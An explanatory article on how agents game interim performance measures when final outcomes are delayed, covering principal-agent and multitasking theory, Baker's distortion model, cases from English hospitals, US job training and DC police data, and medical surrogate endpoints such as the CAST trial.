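# Gaming of interim performance measures when final outcomes are delayed or unmeasurable

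## What is an interim measure, and why judge anyone by one?

An interim measure is a number that people use to judge someone's work in place of a result that is not yet available. Examples are a company's annual earnings, used to judge its chief executive, and pupils' test scores, used to judge their teacher. Gaming means raising the number in ways that do not improve the result, or that harm it. Economists study the problem mainly through principal-agent theory, which deals with how one party gets another to act on its behalf. Writers on public administration describe it in hospitals, police forces and Soviet factories. One statement of the problem in that field is Campbell's law, the claim that using a social indicator for decisions corrupts both the indicator and the process it monitors. Developers of AI systems face a version of the problem too, because they train and select models on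 scores they can compute long before anyone knows how well the models serve their users.

### Principals and agents

The principal is the party that wants a result, called the final outcome, and the agent is the party that acts to produce it. The usual pair is an employer and an employee, but the agent can also be an AI system or an organization, such as a hospital that answers to a health ministry.

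If an employee always acted in both parties' interest, the employer could simply pay a fixed salary. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' lay account of the work that won Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström that year's economics prize, explains that incentive problems arise only when the parties' interests differ and the employer cannot fully observe what the employee does. The employer then has only an imperfect measure of the work, but may still want to link pay to it.

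Incentive strength is how much the agent's reward rises when the measure rises by one unit. It is zero for someone on a fixed salary and high for a salesperson paid on commission. The reward need not be money. In the early 2000s, English hospital managers could be fired for poor results on government targets, and they risked public embarrassment because the government published a "star rating" for every health care organization. Much of the best-documented gaming comes from this regime, which Bevan and Hood studied in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

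A software maintainer's employer counts the features she ships each quarter. She also decides whether to write tests, clear out duplicated logic, or leave notes for the next person. None of that changes the quarter's count, but about two years later it can determine whether altering the code takes an afternoon or a month. The employer is the principal and the maintainer is the agent. The count of features is the interim measure, and the final outcome is the software's value over its life, including what it costs to keep running. If the employer pays a bonus for each feature, the size of that bonus is the incentive strength. The count is a reasonable measure because users want features, but it is incomplete because it leaves out how easy the code will be to change.

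*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes a position much like hers on a factory floor. Workers there produce output and also look after the machines, and if their employer pays by the piece, they may abuse or neglect the equipment. The paper also covers the case where the unmeasured part of the job is the change in an asset's value. Accountants mostly write assets down on a fixed schedule from historical cost, so a year of bad care does not show up in the books, whether the asset is a machine or a codebase.

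### Why the final outcome is out of reach

Often the outcome can be measured but arrives too late. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, studied a US federal program, set up under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, in which more than 620 local centers trained people who were poor or faced serious barriers to work. The program aimed to teach skills that would raise trainees' earnings for the rest of their lives. The Department of Labor could not wait that long, so it looked at whether trainees had a job on the day they left the program. This measure could overstate or understate the benefit of training. Many trainees moved in and out of work from week to week, and someone with only a loose attachment to the labor market counted as a success if they happened to be employed that day. Good training, on the other hand, might show no benefit in the first weeks,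 because the earnings gap between trained and untrained people may widen over the years.

Chief executives also make decisions that take a long time to play out, but the owners of a listed company can watch the share price, which reflects investors' estimates of future profits. Courty and Marschke point out that job training has no equivalent summary of its long-term effects. The maintainer's employer lacks one too, because tidy code has no market price.

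Other outcomes cannot be measured at all, however long one waits. Holmstrom and Milgrom set out the case of critics of paying teachers by test scores, who worry about curiosity and creative thinking, which an examiner could not measure even years later. Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between indicators that work as "dials", which measure performance well, and those that work as "tin openers", which only give a reason to investigate and are liable to raise false alarms and miss real failures. Most indicators in health care are tin openers, and some parts of the work have no usable data of either sort.

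Other outcomes can be observed but not interpreted without a comparison. Suppose a trainee earns a decent wage two years after her course. The program's contribution is the difference between that wage and what she would have earned without the course, but no one ever observes the second figure, called the counterfactual. The Department of Labor's measure counted employed trainees whether or not the training had got them their jobs. To correct for this, the Department adjusted each center's standard for the local labor market and the kind of people the center enrolled, and hoped that the gap between result and standard would reflect the center's own work.

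The right remedy depends on which obstacle is present. A better forecast helps when the outcome is late, and a comparison group helps when the counterfactual is missing, but neither helps when no one can measure the quality in question. The maintainer's employer faces all three obstacles, though mostly delay. After two years he will know how long changes to the code take, but not how long they would have taken had the maintainer worked differently. He may never be able to measure whether a newcomer can read the code without asking for help.

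### Why principals do not wait

Few principals can wait for the final outcome, even where waiting would work. Feedback is most useful while the agent can still act on it, and an employer who says nothing to the maintainer for two years will by then have two years of code written the same way. Courty and Marschke describe this as a trade-off between prompt measures and accurate ones, because a longer follow-up makes the measure more expensive and less useful for managing or motivating people. US agencies faced the same problem when a 1993 law required them to set performance goals, and many told government auditors that turning long-term aims into annual targets was particularly hard.

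The maintainer may also have left before the quality of her code is clear, and so may the manager who hired her. Their successors then inherit problems or benefits they did not create. And good evidence is expensive. The one experimental evaluation of the job-training program covered 16 centers, took seven years and cost, by one estimate, more than $21 million.

The main reason to use interim measures is that decisions must be made before final outcomes are known. The job-training program gave centers budget increases based on one fiscal year's results because it had to set the next year's budget. An employer who must decide in December whether to renew the maintainer's contract will use the evidence he has then. If he refuses to count features, he will fall back on impressions of how busy and able she seems, which are also early evidence but harder to check.

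### What gaming looks like

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, define gaming as an agent exploiting an incentive scheme for its own benefit and against its designer's objectives. Bevan and Hood describe gaming as "hitting the target and missing the point", and also include any drop in performance where no target applies. An agent can game a scheme under either definition without lying or breaking a rule.

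In economic theory, the most common form of gaming is shifting effort from unmeasured work to measured work. One large English hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Incident reports showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher. A parliamentary committee publicized the case in 2003. The Royal College of Ophthalmologists' *Submission of written evidence* (2025) reports that follow-up appointments in England still had no specific waiting-list target and that the health service did not regularly publish the data. The College represents eye doctors and was asking for more attention to their field, but the absence of a target is a matter of record.

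An agent can also select easy cases. Bevan and Hood had anecdotal evidence that when health authorities publish surgeons' death rates, some surgeons become reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who have the most to gain from surgery. Only about 2 percent of operations end in death, so a single extra death changes a surgeon's figures for the year dramatically.

Organizations can also improve their scores through timing and classification. Job-training centers had up to 90 days after a trainee's last service to close the case, and were judged on the trainee's employment status on the closing day. On average, they closed the cases of employed trainees at once and held the others open in the hope that a job would turn up. English hospitals had a target to get emergency patients into a bed within 12 hours of admission, and some responded by putting trolleys in hallways and classing them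 as beds.

The last form of gaming is falsification. English ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that staff in a third of the services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit. Graphs of the corrected times showed a spike at eight minutes and too few responses just after it, whereas accurately recorded times tail off in an uneven slope.

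The maintainer can do all of these things. She can skip the tests and write another feature, or pick the smallest requests from the backlog. She can split one feature into three, or hold a finished one back until January if December's total is already high enough. If she is desperate, she can mark a feature that does not work as shipped. These categories overlap. For example, renaming a trolley as a bed is reclassification to the manager but may look like a falsehood to the patient lying on it. *Muddled, massaging, manœuvring or manipulated* (2008), a typology of gaming in organizations that separates measurement from reporting, also cautions that one case may not fit a single category.

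An auditor can catch falsification by comparing the record with the work. That comparison won't reveal diversion of effort, because the work itself has changed and the record describes it accurately. At the eye hospital, an auditor could have checked every new patient's waiting time and found no errors.

### Gaming, honest error and lack of skill

A reported number can be wrong without anyone having gamed it. When auditors spot-checked 41 English hospital trusts in 2002, they found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19, but evidence of deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at only three. An earlier inquiry had found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists. The causes ranged from junior staff following an established but mistaken procedure to what looked like deliberate manipulation.

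A recent dispute over police statistics in Washington, D.C. shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell these apart. Police officers there classify the crimes that are used to judge their department. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) describes an inherent incentive to influence the numbers in any such arrangement, and records that the department disbanded its independent review unit around 2013 and never replaced it. The inspectors examined the controls and did not try to establish whether past figures were accurate. Fields (2026), in *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls*, reported for the Associated Press that the inspectors indicated no fraud or intent, while federal prosecutors had found a significant number of reports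 misclassified in ways that made crime look lower. The prosecutors brought no charges, though the department put 13 officers on leave. In Fox 5 DC's *Several DC police leaders face termination amid crime data probe, Post reports*, a lawyer for one captain facing dismissal said that managers were correcting misclassifications, which was common practice, even if department policy forbade supervisors to change other officers' reports. She also believed that some officials may have altered figures for their own benefit, which would involve the same kind of edit to a report.

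Gaming can be distinguished from error or good practice by whether the behavior follows the reward. Careless timekeeping would not produce a cluster of recorded ambulance arrivals at exactly eight minutes. Courty and Marschke found similar evidence in job-training centers, which often reached the end of the fiscal year with the cases of some unemployed trainees still open. Centers that were far above their employment standard, or too far below to reach it, tended to close those cases sooner than centers for which a few more failures might decide whether they won an award. A trainee's need for further help does not depend on how close her center is to a target, so the pattern is hard to explain as good training practice.

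Lack of skill also differs from gaming. In the 1990s the children's heart surgery unit at the Bristol Royal Infirmary had a very high death rate, and the hospital did not try to conceal the evidence. Bevan and Hood class it among the "honest triers", who broadly share the goals of those above them and do not fiddle the data. Their "reactive gamers" also broadly share those goals but game the targets when they have reason and opportunity, so gaming does not require bad intentions toward patients or the public. The maintainer's employer could confuse gaming with lack of skill. A programmer who ships many features on top of tangled code may be neglecting the structure because improving it earns her nothing, or she may not know how to improve it. The feature count and the code look alike in both cases, but a smaller bonus per feature would help only in the first.

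## Why does rewarding measured work draw effort away from unmeasured work?

The right bonus per feature depends mainly on whether writing features makes the maintainer less willing to look after the structure of the code. Holmstrom and Milgrom studied this question in a 1991 paper, using a model in which an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them. Economists call the theory that grew out of their paper multitasking.

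### The model

The agent splits her effort between two tasks. She puts t₁ into work that her principal can measure, such as writing features, and t₂ into work that he cannot, such as keeping the code easy to change. The principal gets a benefit of B(t₁, t₂). The agent bears a private cost of C(t₁, t₂), which is the money value of her fatigue and lost time, minus any enjoyment she gets from the work. The principal sees neither effort. He sees only a measure,

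x = t₁ + noise,

where the noise averages zero and has variance s². The maintainer's count might come out high, for example, because users happened to ask for easy features that quarter.

The agent receives a·x + f, where x is the measure, f is a fixed salary, and a is the incentive strength, or the bonus per unit of x.

The principal is indifferent to risk, but the agent dislikes it, and r measures how strongly. Because x depends partly on luck, a bonus makes her income uncertain. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the noise follows a normal distribution and that the agent's dislike of a given gamble does not depend on how rich she is. The contract is then worth this much to her:

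a·t₁ + f − C(t₁, t₂) − ½·r·a²·s²

The last term is the price she puts on the uncertainty. The principal expects to keep B − a·t₁ − f. When we add the two amounts, the pay cancels out and leaves a joint surplus of

B − C − ½·r·a²·s².

The salary f affects only how the two of them split this surplus, so both can gain from choosing the bonus that makes it largest, given the efforts the agent will choose in response.

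### How strong the bonus should be

The agent works on each task until a little more effort would cost her as much as it earns. C₁ and C₂ are the rates at which her cost rises with t₁ and t₂, and C₁₂ is the rate at which C₂ rises with t₁. She earns an amount a per unit of measured work and nothing for unmeasured work, so she chooses efforts at which C₁ = a and C₂ = 0.

If the principal raises the bonus slightly, the agent's measured effort t₁ rises by 1/(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂) for each unit of bonus. To keep C₂ at zero, she changes her unmeasured effort t₂ by −C₁₂/C₂₂ for each extra unit of t₁. If C₁₂ is positive, t₂ falls, which is called effort substitution.

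Each extra unit of t₁ brings the principal B₁ but loses him B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂ in unmeasured work. It also costs the agent a, because she was already working up to the point where C₁ = a. (The change in t₂ costs her nothing at the margin, since C₂ = 0.) The higher bonus adds r·a·s² to the cost of risk. At the best bonus, the gain from extra effort just equals the cost of extra risk:

(B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂ − a) / (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂) = r·a·s²

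Solving for a gives

a = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·s²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

The numerator is the value of a unit of measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The sign of C₁₂ matters most. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, so an afternoon of writing features makes the maintainer more reluctant to tidy up. The bonus should be lower than the features alone would justify. If C₁₂ is zero, the unmeasured task drops out and the formula becomes B₁/(1 + r·s²·C₁₁), the bonus for an agent with only one task.

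If C₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements, and the bonus should be higher. This could happen if the maintainer has to read the surrounding code to write a feature, and finds it easier to tidy code that she has just read. Similarly, Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that the case for rewarding test scores is stronger if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking. C₁₂ measures only how the tasks interact in the agent's own costs. The principal may also value features more when the code is tidy, but the formula has no separate term for this because it does not affect how an agent with a given bonus divides her time.

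The denominator accounts for risk. The bonus should be weaker if the agent dislikes risk more or if the measure is noisier. It should also be weaker if C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂ is large, because the agent then barely responds to the bonus, and the principal compensates her for a lot of risk in return for little effort.

If the measure is perfectly accurate, s² is zero and the denominator is 1, but the numerator does not change. The employer could therefore count features without error and still have good reason to pay little or nothing for them.

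### The maintainer's bonus

Suppose the maintainer's private cost is

C = (t₁² + t₂²)/2 + ½·t₁·t₂ − t₁ − t₂.

The squared terms make each kind of work more tiring as she does more of it. The product term, with C₁₂ = ½, makes each kind more tiring as she does more of the other. The last two terms represent her satisfaction in the work, which leads her to do some of each kind without a bonus. Suppose also that she does not mind risk and that a feature is worth 1 to her employer. Then her efforts are t₁ = ⅔ + 4a/3 and t₂ = ⅔ − 2a/3, and the best bonus is 1 − B₂/2, where B₂ is the value of a unit of maintainability.

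| Bonus per feature | Effort on features | Effort on maintainability | Surplus if maintainability is worth 1 | Surplus if worth 2 | Surplus if worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.17 | 2.50 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Suppose a programmer earns a bonus of 1 per feature, which is exactly what a feature is worth. This bonus would be ideal if features were her whole job. It triples the number of features she produces, but she stops maintaining the code. If maintainability is worth 1, she and her employer are together no better off than with no bonus. If it is worth 3, their combined surplus is 40 percent lower than with no bonus.

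The best bonus is 0.5 if maintainability is worth 1, zero if it is worth 2, and −0.5 if it is worth 3. A negative bonus is a fine for each feature, which would be hard to enforce because she could finish features and leave them out of the count. In practice, the employer would probably set the bonus at zero instead.

Even the best bonus is a poor substitute for measuring both kinds of work. If maintainability is worth 1 and the employer could pay for each task at its full value, the worker would put 1.33 into each and the surplus would be 2.67, compared with 2.17 under the best bonus. Risk lowers the best bonus further, from 0.5 to about 0.29 in the same case if r·s² equals 1.

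### When a fixed wage is best

Effort substitution is strongest when the agent's cost of effort depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂, so that an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that such an agent is content to work up to some total, T, and needs a reward only for working beyond it.

The paper's example is a contractor remodeling a house. The homeowner can check whether he finishes on time, but she cannot measure his courtesy, his attention to detail or the quality of his advice. If he puts no effort into these, the job is worth nothing to her. Under the paper's Proposition 1, the best linear contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

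The proof has three cases. On a fixed wage, the contractor works for T hours and does not care how he divides them, so he is willing to divide them as the homeowner asks. With any positive bonus for finishing sooner, an hour spent on speed earns him more than an hour of care, so he spends all his time on speed and the job becomes worthless. With a negative bonus, he spends no time on speed, and the homeowner could have had the same division of his time on a fixed wage without exposing him to any risk.

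Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why home remodeling contracts rarely reward timely completion, although delays are common and can be very disruptive. Contracts in commercial construction, where buyers are better able to specify and monitor quality, often do reward it. Another plausible explanation they mention is that homeowners often change the design partway through, which would nullify a deadline clause.

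A principal with even a poor measure of quality has more options. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes two ways to encourage work that is hard to measure: pay for whatever measure of it exists, or pay less for the work that competes with it. If each hour spent on one task is an hour taken from the other, and both tasks are essential, the two bonuses must be equal, or the agent will drop the task that pays less. Noise in the quality measure then lowers both bonuses. Holmström thinks this kind of imbalance probably contributed to BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive, and exploration results were easier to measure than whether crews followed every safety rule.

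The same framework can describe manipulation if the second task is an activity that raises the measure but is worth nothing to the principal. The bonus should again be below the full value of real work. Holmström's example is Wells Fargo, which measured its branch managers' sales daily. Some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. These accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it later paid $185 million in penalties. Economists call such a mismatch between a measure and the principal's goal distortion, and George Baker developed a general treatment of it.

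### When the unmeasured work changes the value of an asset

The version of the model closest to delayed outcomes has the agent look after an asset. Her effort t₁ produces output for sale now, and her effort t₂, along with chance, changes the asset's future value. The principal has no measure of that change on which to base her pay, but the asset's owner receives the gain or loss. Holmstrom and Milgrom call the agent an employee if the principal owns the asset, and an independent contractor if the agent owns it.

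Proposition 2 applies when both tasks matter enough that an agent who divides T hours well between them creates at least as much surplus as one who works on a single task for as long as is worthwhile. An employee should then receive a fixed wage, because any bonus for output would lead her to stop looking after the asset. Whenever independent contracting is the better arrangement, the contractor should receive a bonus for output, because she already has a reason to look after the asset and would otherwise neglect current output.

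The choice between contracting and employment depends on risk. With no noise in output or asset value, a contractor who receives the full value of her output makes the choices that maximize the surplus, and no employee can match her. As noise or her dislike of risk increases, the surplus from contracting falls, while the surplus from employment stays the same because a fixed wage exposes the employee to neither kind of noise. The result that employees should get no bonus at all depends on the assumption that effort on one task is a perfect substitute for effort on the other. With a more general quadratic cost, an employee might get some bonus, but always a smaller one than a contractor.

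If the maintainer owned the software and sold it to customers herself, she would bear the cost of every slow change, and customers could safely pay her a high price per feature. But the model includes no delay, since the agent chooses her efforts once and the owner receives the change in value at the same time as everything else. A maintainer who owned her code but planned to sell it next year would look after it only to the extent that buyers could tell good code from bad.

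Holmstrom and Milgrom cite business practices that fit the proposition. At the time, chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales, so they kept at least 90 percent of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives tied to sales or profit. Among electronics manufacturers, difficulty measuring an individual's sales best predicted that a firm would employ its own salespeople instead of using independent agents. This evidence is only suggestive, because the firms chose these arrangements themselves and may have had other reasons for them.

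### What the argument depends on

The case for weak incentives requires the agent to do some unmeasured work without a reward. Suppose the maintainer took no satisfaction in her work, so that the terms −t₁ − t₂ disappeared from her cost. She would never tidy the code, with or without a bonus. A bonus for features would then draw no effort away from tidying, so the employer's best policy would be to pay the full value of 1 per feature. Models with a single task usually assume that no one works without incentive pay. That assumption is harmless with one task, but Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that it can matter a great deal with several.

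The effect also requires that working more on one task makes further effort on the other harder for the agent. Whether this happens depends on the job. The analysis assumes that pay rises linearly with measured performance, although real bonus schemes often have targets and thresholds.

Linear pay is not an obvious choice. In his lecture, Holmström describes an example by the economist James Mirrlees in which an agent chooses her effort once and normally distributed noise then affects the result. The principal can get as close as he likes to the ideal outcome by paying a fixed wage and imposing a terrible penalty for extremely bad results. Such results are overwhelming evidence of slacking, so a diligent agent almost never suffers the penalty. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic, and it led him and Milgrom to look for what it left out.

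In *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987) model an agent who watches her results accumulate and adjusts her effort as she goes. Such an agent can exploit a complicated pay scheme. For example, a salesperson who gets a bonus for reaching a monthly target may delay sales if she has already reached the target, or is far short of it near the end of the month, to get a head start on the next one. If she earns the same amount for every sale, she has no reason to delay them.

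In the simplest version of the 1987 model, the agent makes one sale or none in each period and chooses her effort after seeing everything that has happened so far. The principal sees the whole sequence and pays her at the end. The best contract pays the same bonus for every sale, even though he could reward early sales, streaks or a late recovery. Her total pay then depends only on the final number of sales, and she works equally hard in every period. In a continuous version, her effort sets the average rate at which a randomly fluctuating total rises, and the best contract is likewise linear in the final total.

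The result depends on the agent's attitude to risk and on treating her cost of effort as a financial cost. Her past earnings do not affect her willingness to take the next gamble, so she faces the same problem in every period and the principal has no reason to change the bonus. The model in which she can adjust her effort also justifies the simpler 1991 model, in which she chooses her effort once and pay is linear, because both have the same solution.

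An employer in this setting should therefore ignore interim results except for what they add to the final total. But he must be able to see that total, and it must capture everything he wants to reward, which the maintainer's feature count does not. Holmström and Milgrom consider the model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, where profits build up from steady effort. However, Holmström explains in his lecture that pay should depend on any signal, including a delayed one, that adds to what the employer knows about the worker's actions.

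Later theorists found that exact linearity depends heavily on a model's assumptions, though simple contracts also arise outside the 1987 setting. Edmans and Gabaix (2009), in *Tractability in Incentive Contracting*, derived simple contracts for agents with other attitudes to risk by assuming that the noise arrives before the agent acts in each period. Sannikov (2008) found that the best contract in a more general model is roughly linear over short periods but non-linear in complex ways over the long run. Hemmer (2017), in *Aggregation and Convexity in the Provision of Dynamic Incentives*, changed the agent's preferences and derived a contract that adds a convex part to the linear one, so that an extra unit of performance earns more at higher levels of performance.

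### Does paying for quantity lower quality?

To test the theory's central prediction, a researcher has to measure work that the employer does not. Hong, Hossain and colleagues did this in five factories in Fujian, China, for *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2015). The 126 workers packed or assembled clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Their managers recorded how much each person produced, but checked no more than 5 percent of the products and did not trace defects to individuals. The researchers hired inspectors to secretly check every product and record who had made it.

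Sessions usually lasted three days. After a baseline round, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, on average 24 percent above normal output. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups then switched. The bonus was worth roughly 40 percent of base pay.

Output rose by 25.6 percent over the baseline in the bonus round, and by 9.4 percent with the encouraging letter alone. But quality fell in the bonus round. The defect rate, measured as a share of all possible defects, was 0.9 percent in the baseline round, 1.2 percent in the letter-only round and 1.6 percent in the bonus round. After adjusting for differences between workers, Hong and colleagues estimate that the bonus raised the defect rate by 72.4 percent compared with the letter alone. That increase is large relative to a low starting rate, and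 the difference between the raw rates of 1.2 and 1.6 percent is only marginally significant. Output still rose after subtracting defects, so the bonus could well have been worthwhile for a factory where defects cost little.

The results also differed by how the factory normally paid workers. Among those on an hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29.0 percent and defects by 97.0 percent compared with the letter alone. Among those already on a piece rate, output rose by only 3.7 percent and defects did not change significantly. The journal version of the study, *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018), again reported a significant loss of quality only among workers on flat pay.

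Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers were already producing close to their limit. Bartel (2017), in *Multitasking at work*, takes the difference as a warning against generalizing from what happens when an employer introduces an incentive. Piece-rate workers may still shift effort away from quality. According to the theory, they would have done so when they first went onto piece rates, long before the inspectors arrived. The experiment cannot settle this, because the factories gave their workers different tasks and the researchers did not choose who was on which kind of pay.

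Most other studies have found weak effects or none. Hong and colleagues list field experiments by Shearer, by Bandiera and others, and by Hossain and List in which incentives for quantity did not affect quality. Hossain and Li even found that workers on a high piece rate improved the quality of their work without being paid for it, apparently in return for the high rate.

One likely reason is that the employer could often see the unrewarded work. In Edward Lazear's study of windshield installers, workers on piece rates had to redo defective installations at their own cost. Hossain and List found no trade-off in their experiment at one of the five Fujian factories, but they used tasks where managers could observe quality. People who expect to keep working for an employer have reason to protect any quality the employer can see, even if their contract does not mention it.

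A study of academic referees by Chetty, Saez and Sandor fits this explanation. When the *Journal of Public Economics* paid referees to submit reports by a deadline, they worked much faster. The quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, did not change, but their anonymous reports to the papers' authors became slightly shorter.

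## How can one tell whether an early measure will stand in for the final outcome?

A principal who cannot wait for the final outcome must choose among the measures available now. Past records may show which one best predicts the outcome. But once he ties the agent's pay to a measure, the agent will look for ways to raise it, and these may do little for the outcome. The economist George Baker analyzed the losses from this mismatch in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) and *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002).

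### Distortion as an angle

In Baker's 2002 model, the agent chooses how much of each of several actions to take. If a is the list of those amounts, the value to the principal is V = f·a and the measure is P = g·a, plus random error in each. For each action, f gives the amount one unit adds to value, and g gives the amount it adds to the measure. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. Courty and Marschke use almost the same equations for job-training centers in a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011).

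Suppose the agent's cost is half the sum of the squares of her actions, ½|a|². Doing more of one action then makes no other action harder, so there is no effort substitution of the kind in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. She also does nothing without a bonus. If the principal pays b per unit of the measure, she increases each action until one more unit costs as much as it earns, which gives a = b·g. The joint surplus, value minus cost, is

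b(f·g) − ½b²|g|²,

where |g| is the length of g drawn as an arrow. The bonus that makes this largest is

b = (f·g)/|g|² = (|f|/|g|)·cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the arrows f and g. The ratio |f|/|g| only converts units. If the maintainer's employer counted tenths of a feature, g would be ten times as long, the best bonus would be a tenth as large, and she would do the same work. Cos θ measures how well the two arrows line up. It is 1 when they point the same way and zero when they are at right angles.

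The best bonus yields a surplus of ½|f|²·cos²θ. If the principal could pay for value itself, the agent would choose a = f and the surplus would be ½|f|². So when neither of them minds risk, they get a fraction cos²θ of the best possible surplus.

The maintainer's first action is writing features and her second is tidying the code. Her employer counts only features, so g = (1, 0). If a unit of each action is worth the same, f = (1, 1), the angle is 45 degrees, and she and her employer obtain 50 percent of the best surplus. If tidying is worth three times as much, f = (1, 3), the angle is about 72 degrees, and they obtain 10 percent. The best bonus is 1 in both cases. Because writing features doesn't interfere with tidying here, the employer gains nothing by weakening the bonus, and the loss is the value of the tidying she never does.

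The result is different if the second action is gaming. Suppose she can raise the count either by writing a feature or by splitting an existing one in two, which is worth nothing, so that g = (1, 1) and f = (1, 0). The best bonus is now ½, and the pair again obtain half of the largest possible surplus. At a bonus of 1, the full value of a feature, she would put as much effort into splitting as into writing, and her costs would equal the value of the features she wrote, leaving no surplus. If splitting did as much harm as writing did good, f would be (1, −1), the arrows would be at right angles, and no bonus would be worth paying.

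Baker's 1992 model gives a similar formula with only one action. Each day, before she acts, the agent learns how much her effort would add to value and to the measure. A bonus works well if effort raises the measure most on the same days that it raises value most.

Distortion is different from noise, and a principal may have to accept more of one to reduce the other. With a risk-averse agent, the surplus at the best bonus is (f·g)²/(2(|g|² + r·s²)), where r is her dislike of risk and s² is the variance of the noise. Take f = (1, 1) again. Paying for an error-free count of features yields a surplus of 0.5. The software's value over ten years has no distortion, but it also depends on luck. If r·s² is 6, paying for that value yields only 0.25, so the employer would do better with the count even if he could wait. He should prefer the final value only if r·s² is below 2. Sloof and van Praag (2014),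 in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, report Baker's view that distortion may be the more serious problem in most incentive contracts, although the classic theory concentrated on noise.

### Why a good predictor can be a bad target

Principals often choose a measure because it has correlated closely with value in the past. Sloof and van Praag warn that such a correlation cannot reveal distortion that no one has yet had a reason to exploit. In their example, client satisfaction may be a good guide to a salesperson's work until her employer ties her pay to it. She then has a reason to raise it by selling at low prices or giving the products away.

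A small example shows how large the error can be. An employer has three programmers on fixed salaries. Each divides their effort equally between writing features and tidying code, and they differ only in how much work they do. A feature is worth 1 and a unit of tidying is worth 3. The employer then introduces a bonus for features, and the programmers write more of them but tidy as much as before.

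| | Before the bonus: features, value | After, if all respond equally | After, if the least diligent respond most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer A | 1, 4 | 3, 6 | 5, 8 |
| Programmer B | 2, 8 | 4, 10 | 4, 10 |
| Programmer C | 3, 12 | 5, 14 | 3, 12 |
| Total | 6, 24 | 12, 30 | 12, 30 |
| Correlation | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Before the bonus, the feature count predicts value perfectly. Each extra feature goes with 4 extra units of value, because a programmer who writes more also tidies more. The bonus doubles the count but raises value only from 24 to 30, rather than to the 48 the earlier pattern would predict, because each feature written for the bonus adds 1 unit of value and no tidying. In the last column the ranking also reverses, so an employer who promoted the programmer with the most features would pick the one who contributes least.

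### Surrogates in medicine

Medical researchers also use early measures in place of late ones, and the early measures can fail even if no one games them. A trial of a cancer drug may take years to show whether patients live longer, so researchers may measure tumor size instead. They call such a measure a surrogate, meaning that it is used to predict a treatment's effect on a later outcome.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict criterion for using the word. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Statisticians usually write the condition that achieves this as

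W ⊥ Y | S,

where W is the treatment, Y the outcome and S the surrogate. In words, among patients with the same value of the surrogate, knowing who received the treatment gives no further help in predicting the outcome. If a drug shrinks two patients' tumors to the size of an untreated patient's, all three should have the same prospects.

An early measure can correlate closely with the final outcome and still be a poor stand-in for it, because the treatment may affect the outcome in ways that bypass the measure. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of smaller school classes, which may raise pupils' later earnings partly through skills that test scores do not capture. A researcher who relied on the scores would then underestimate the benefit.

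The error can also reverse the sign of the effect. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen when a harmful side effect outweighs the benefit. It can also happen when the surrogate is only a symptom. If an underlying illness both worsens the surrogate and shortens life, a drug that corrects only the surrogate leaves the illness unchanged, so even a mild side effect does net harm.

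The best-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly than other survivors. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra beats, and doctors prescribed them expecting this to prevent deaths. The CAST investigators first gave patients a drug to see whether it suppressed their extra beats. They then randomly assigned the patients in whom it had worked to the drug or a placebo.

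Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported the results in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991). Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Deaths from irregular heart rhythms or cardiac arrest, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, numbered 43 in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group.

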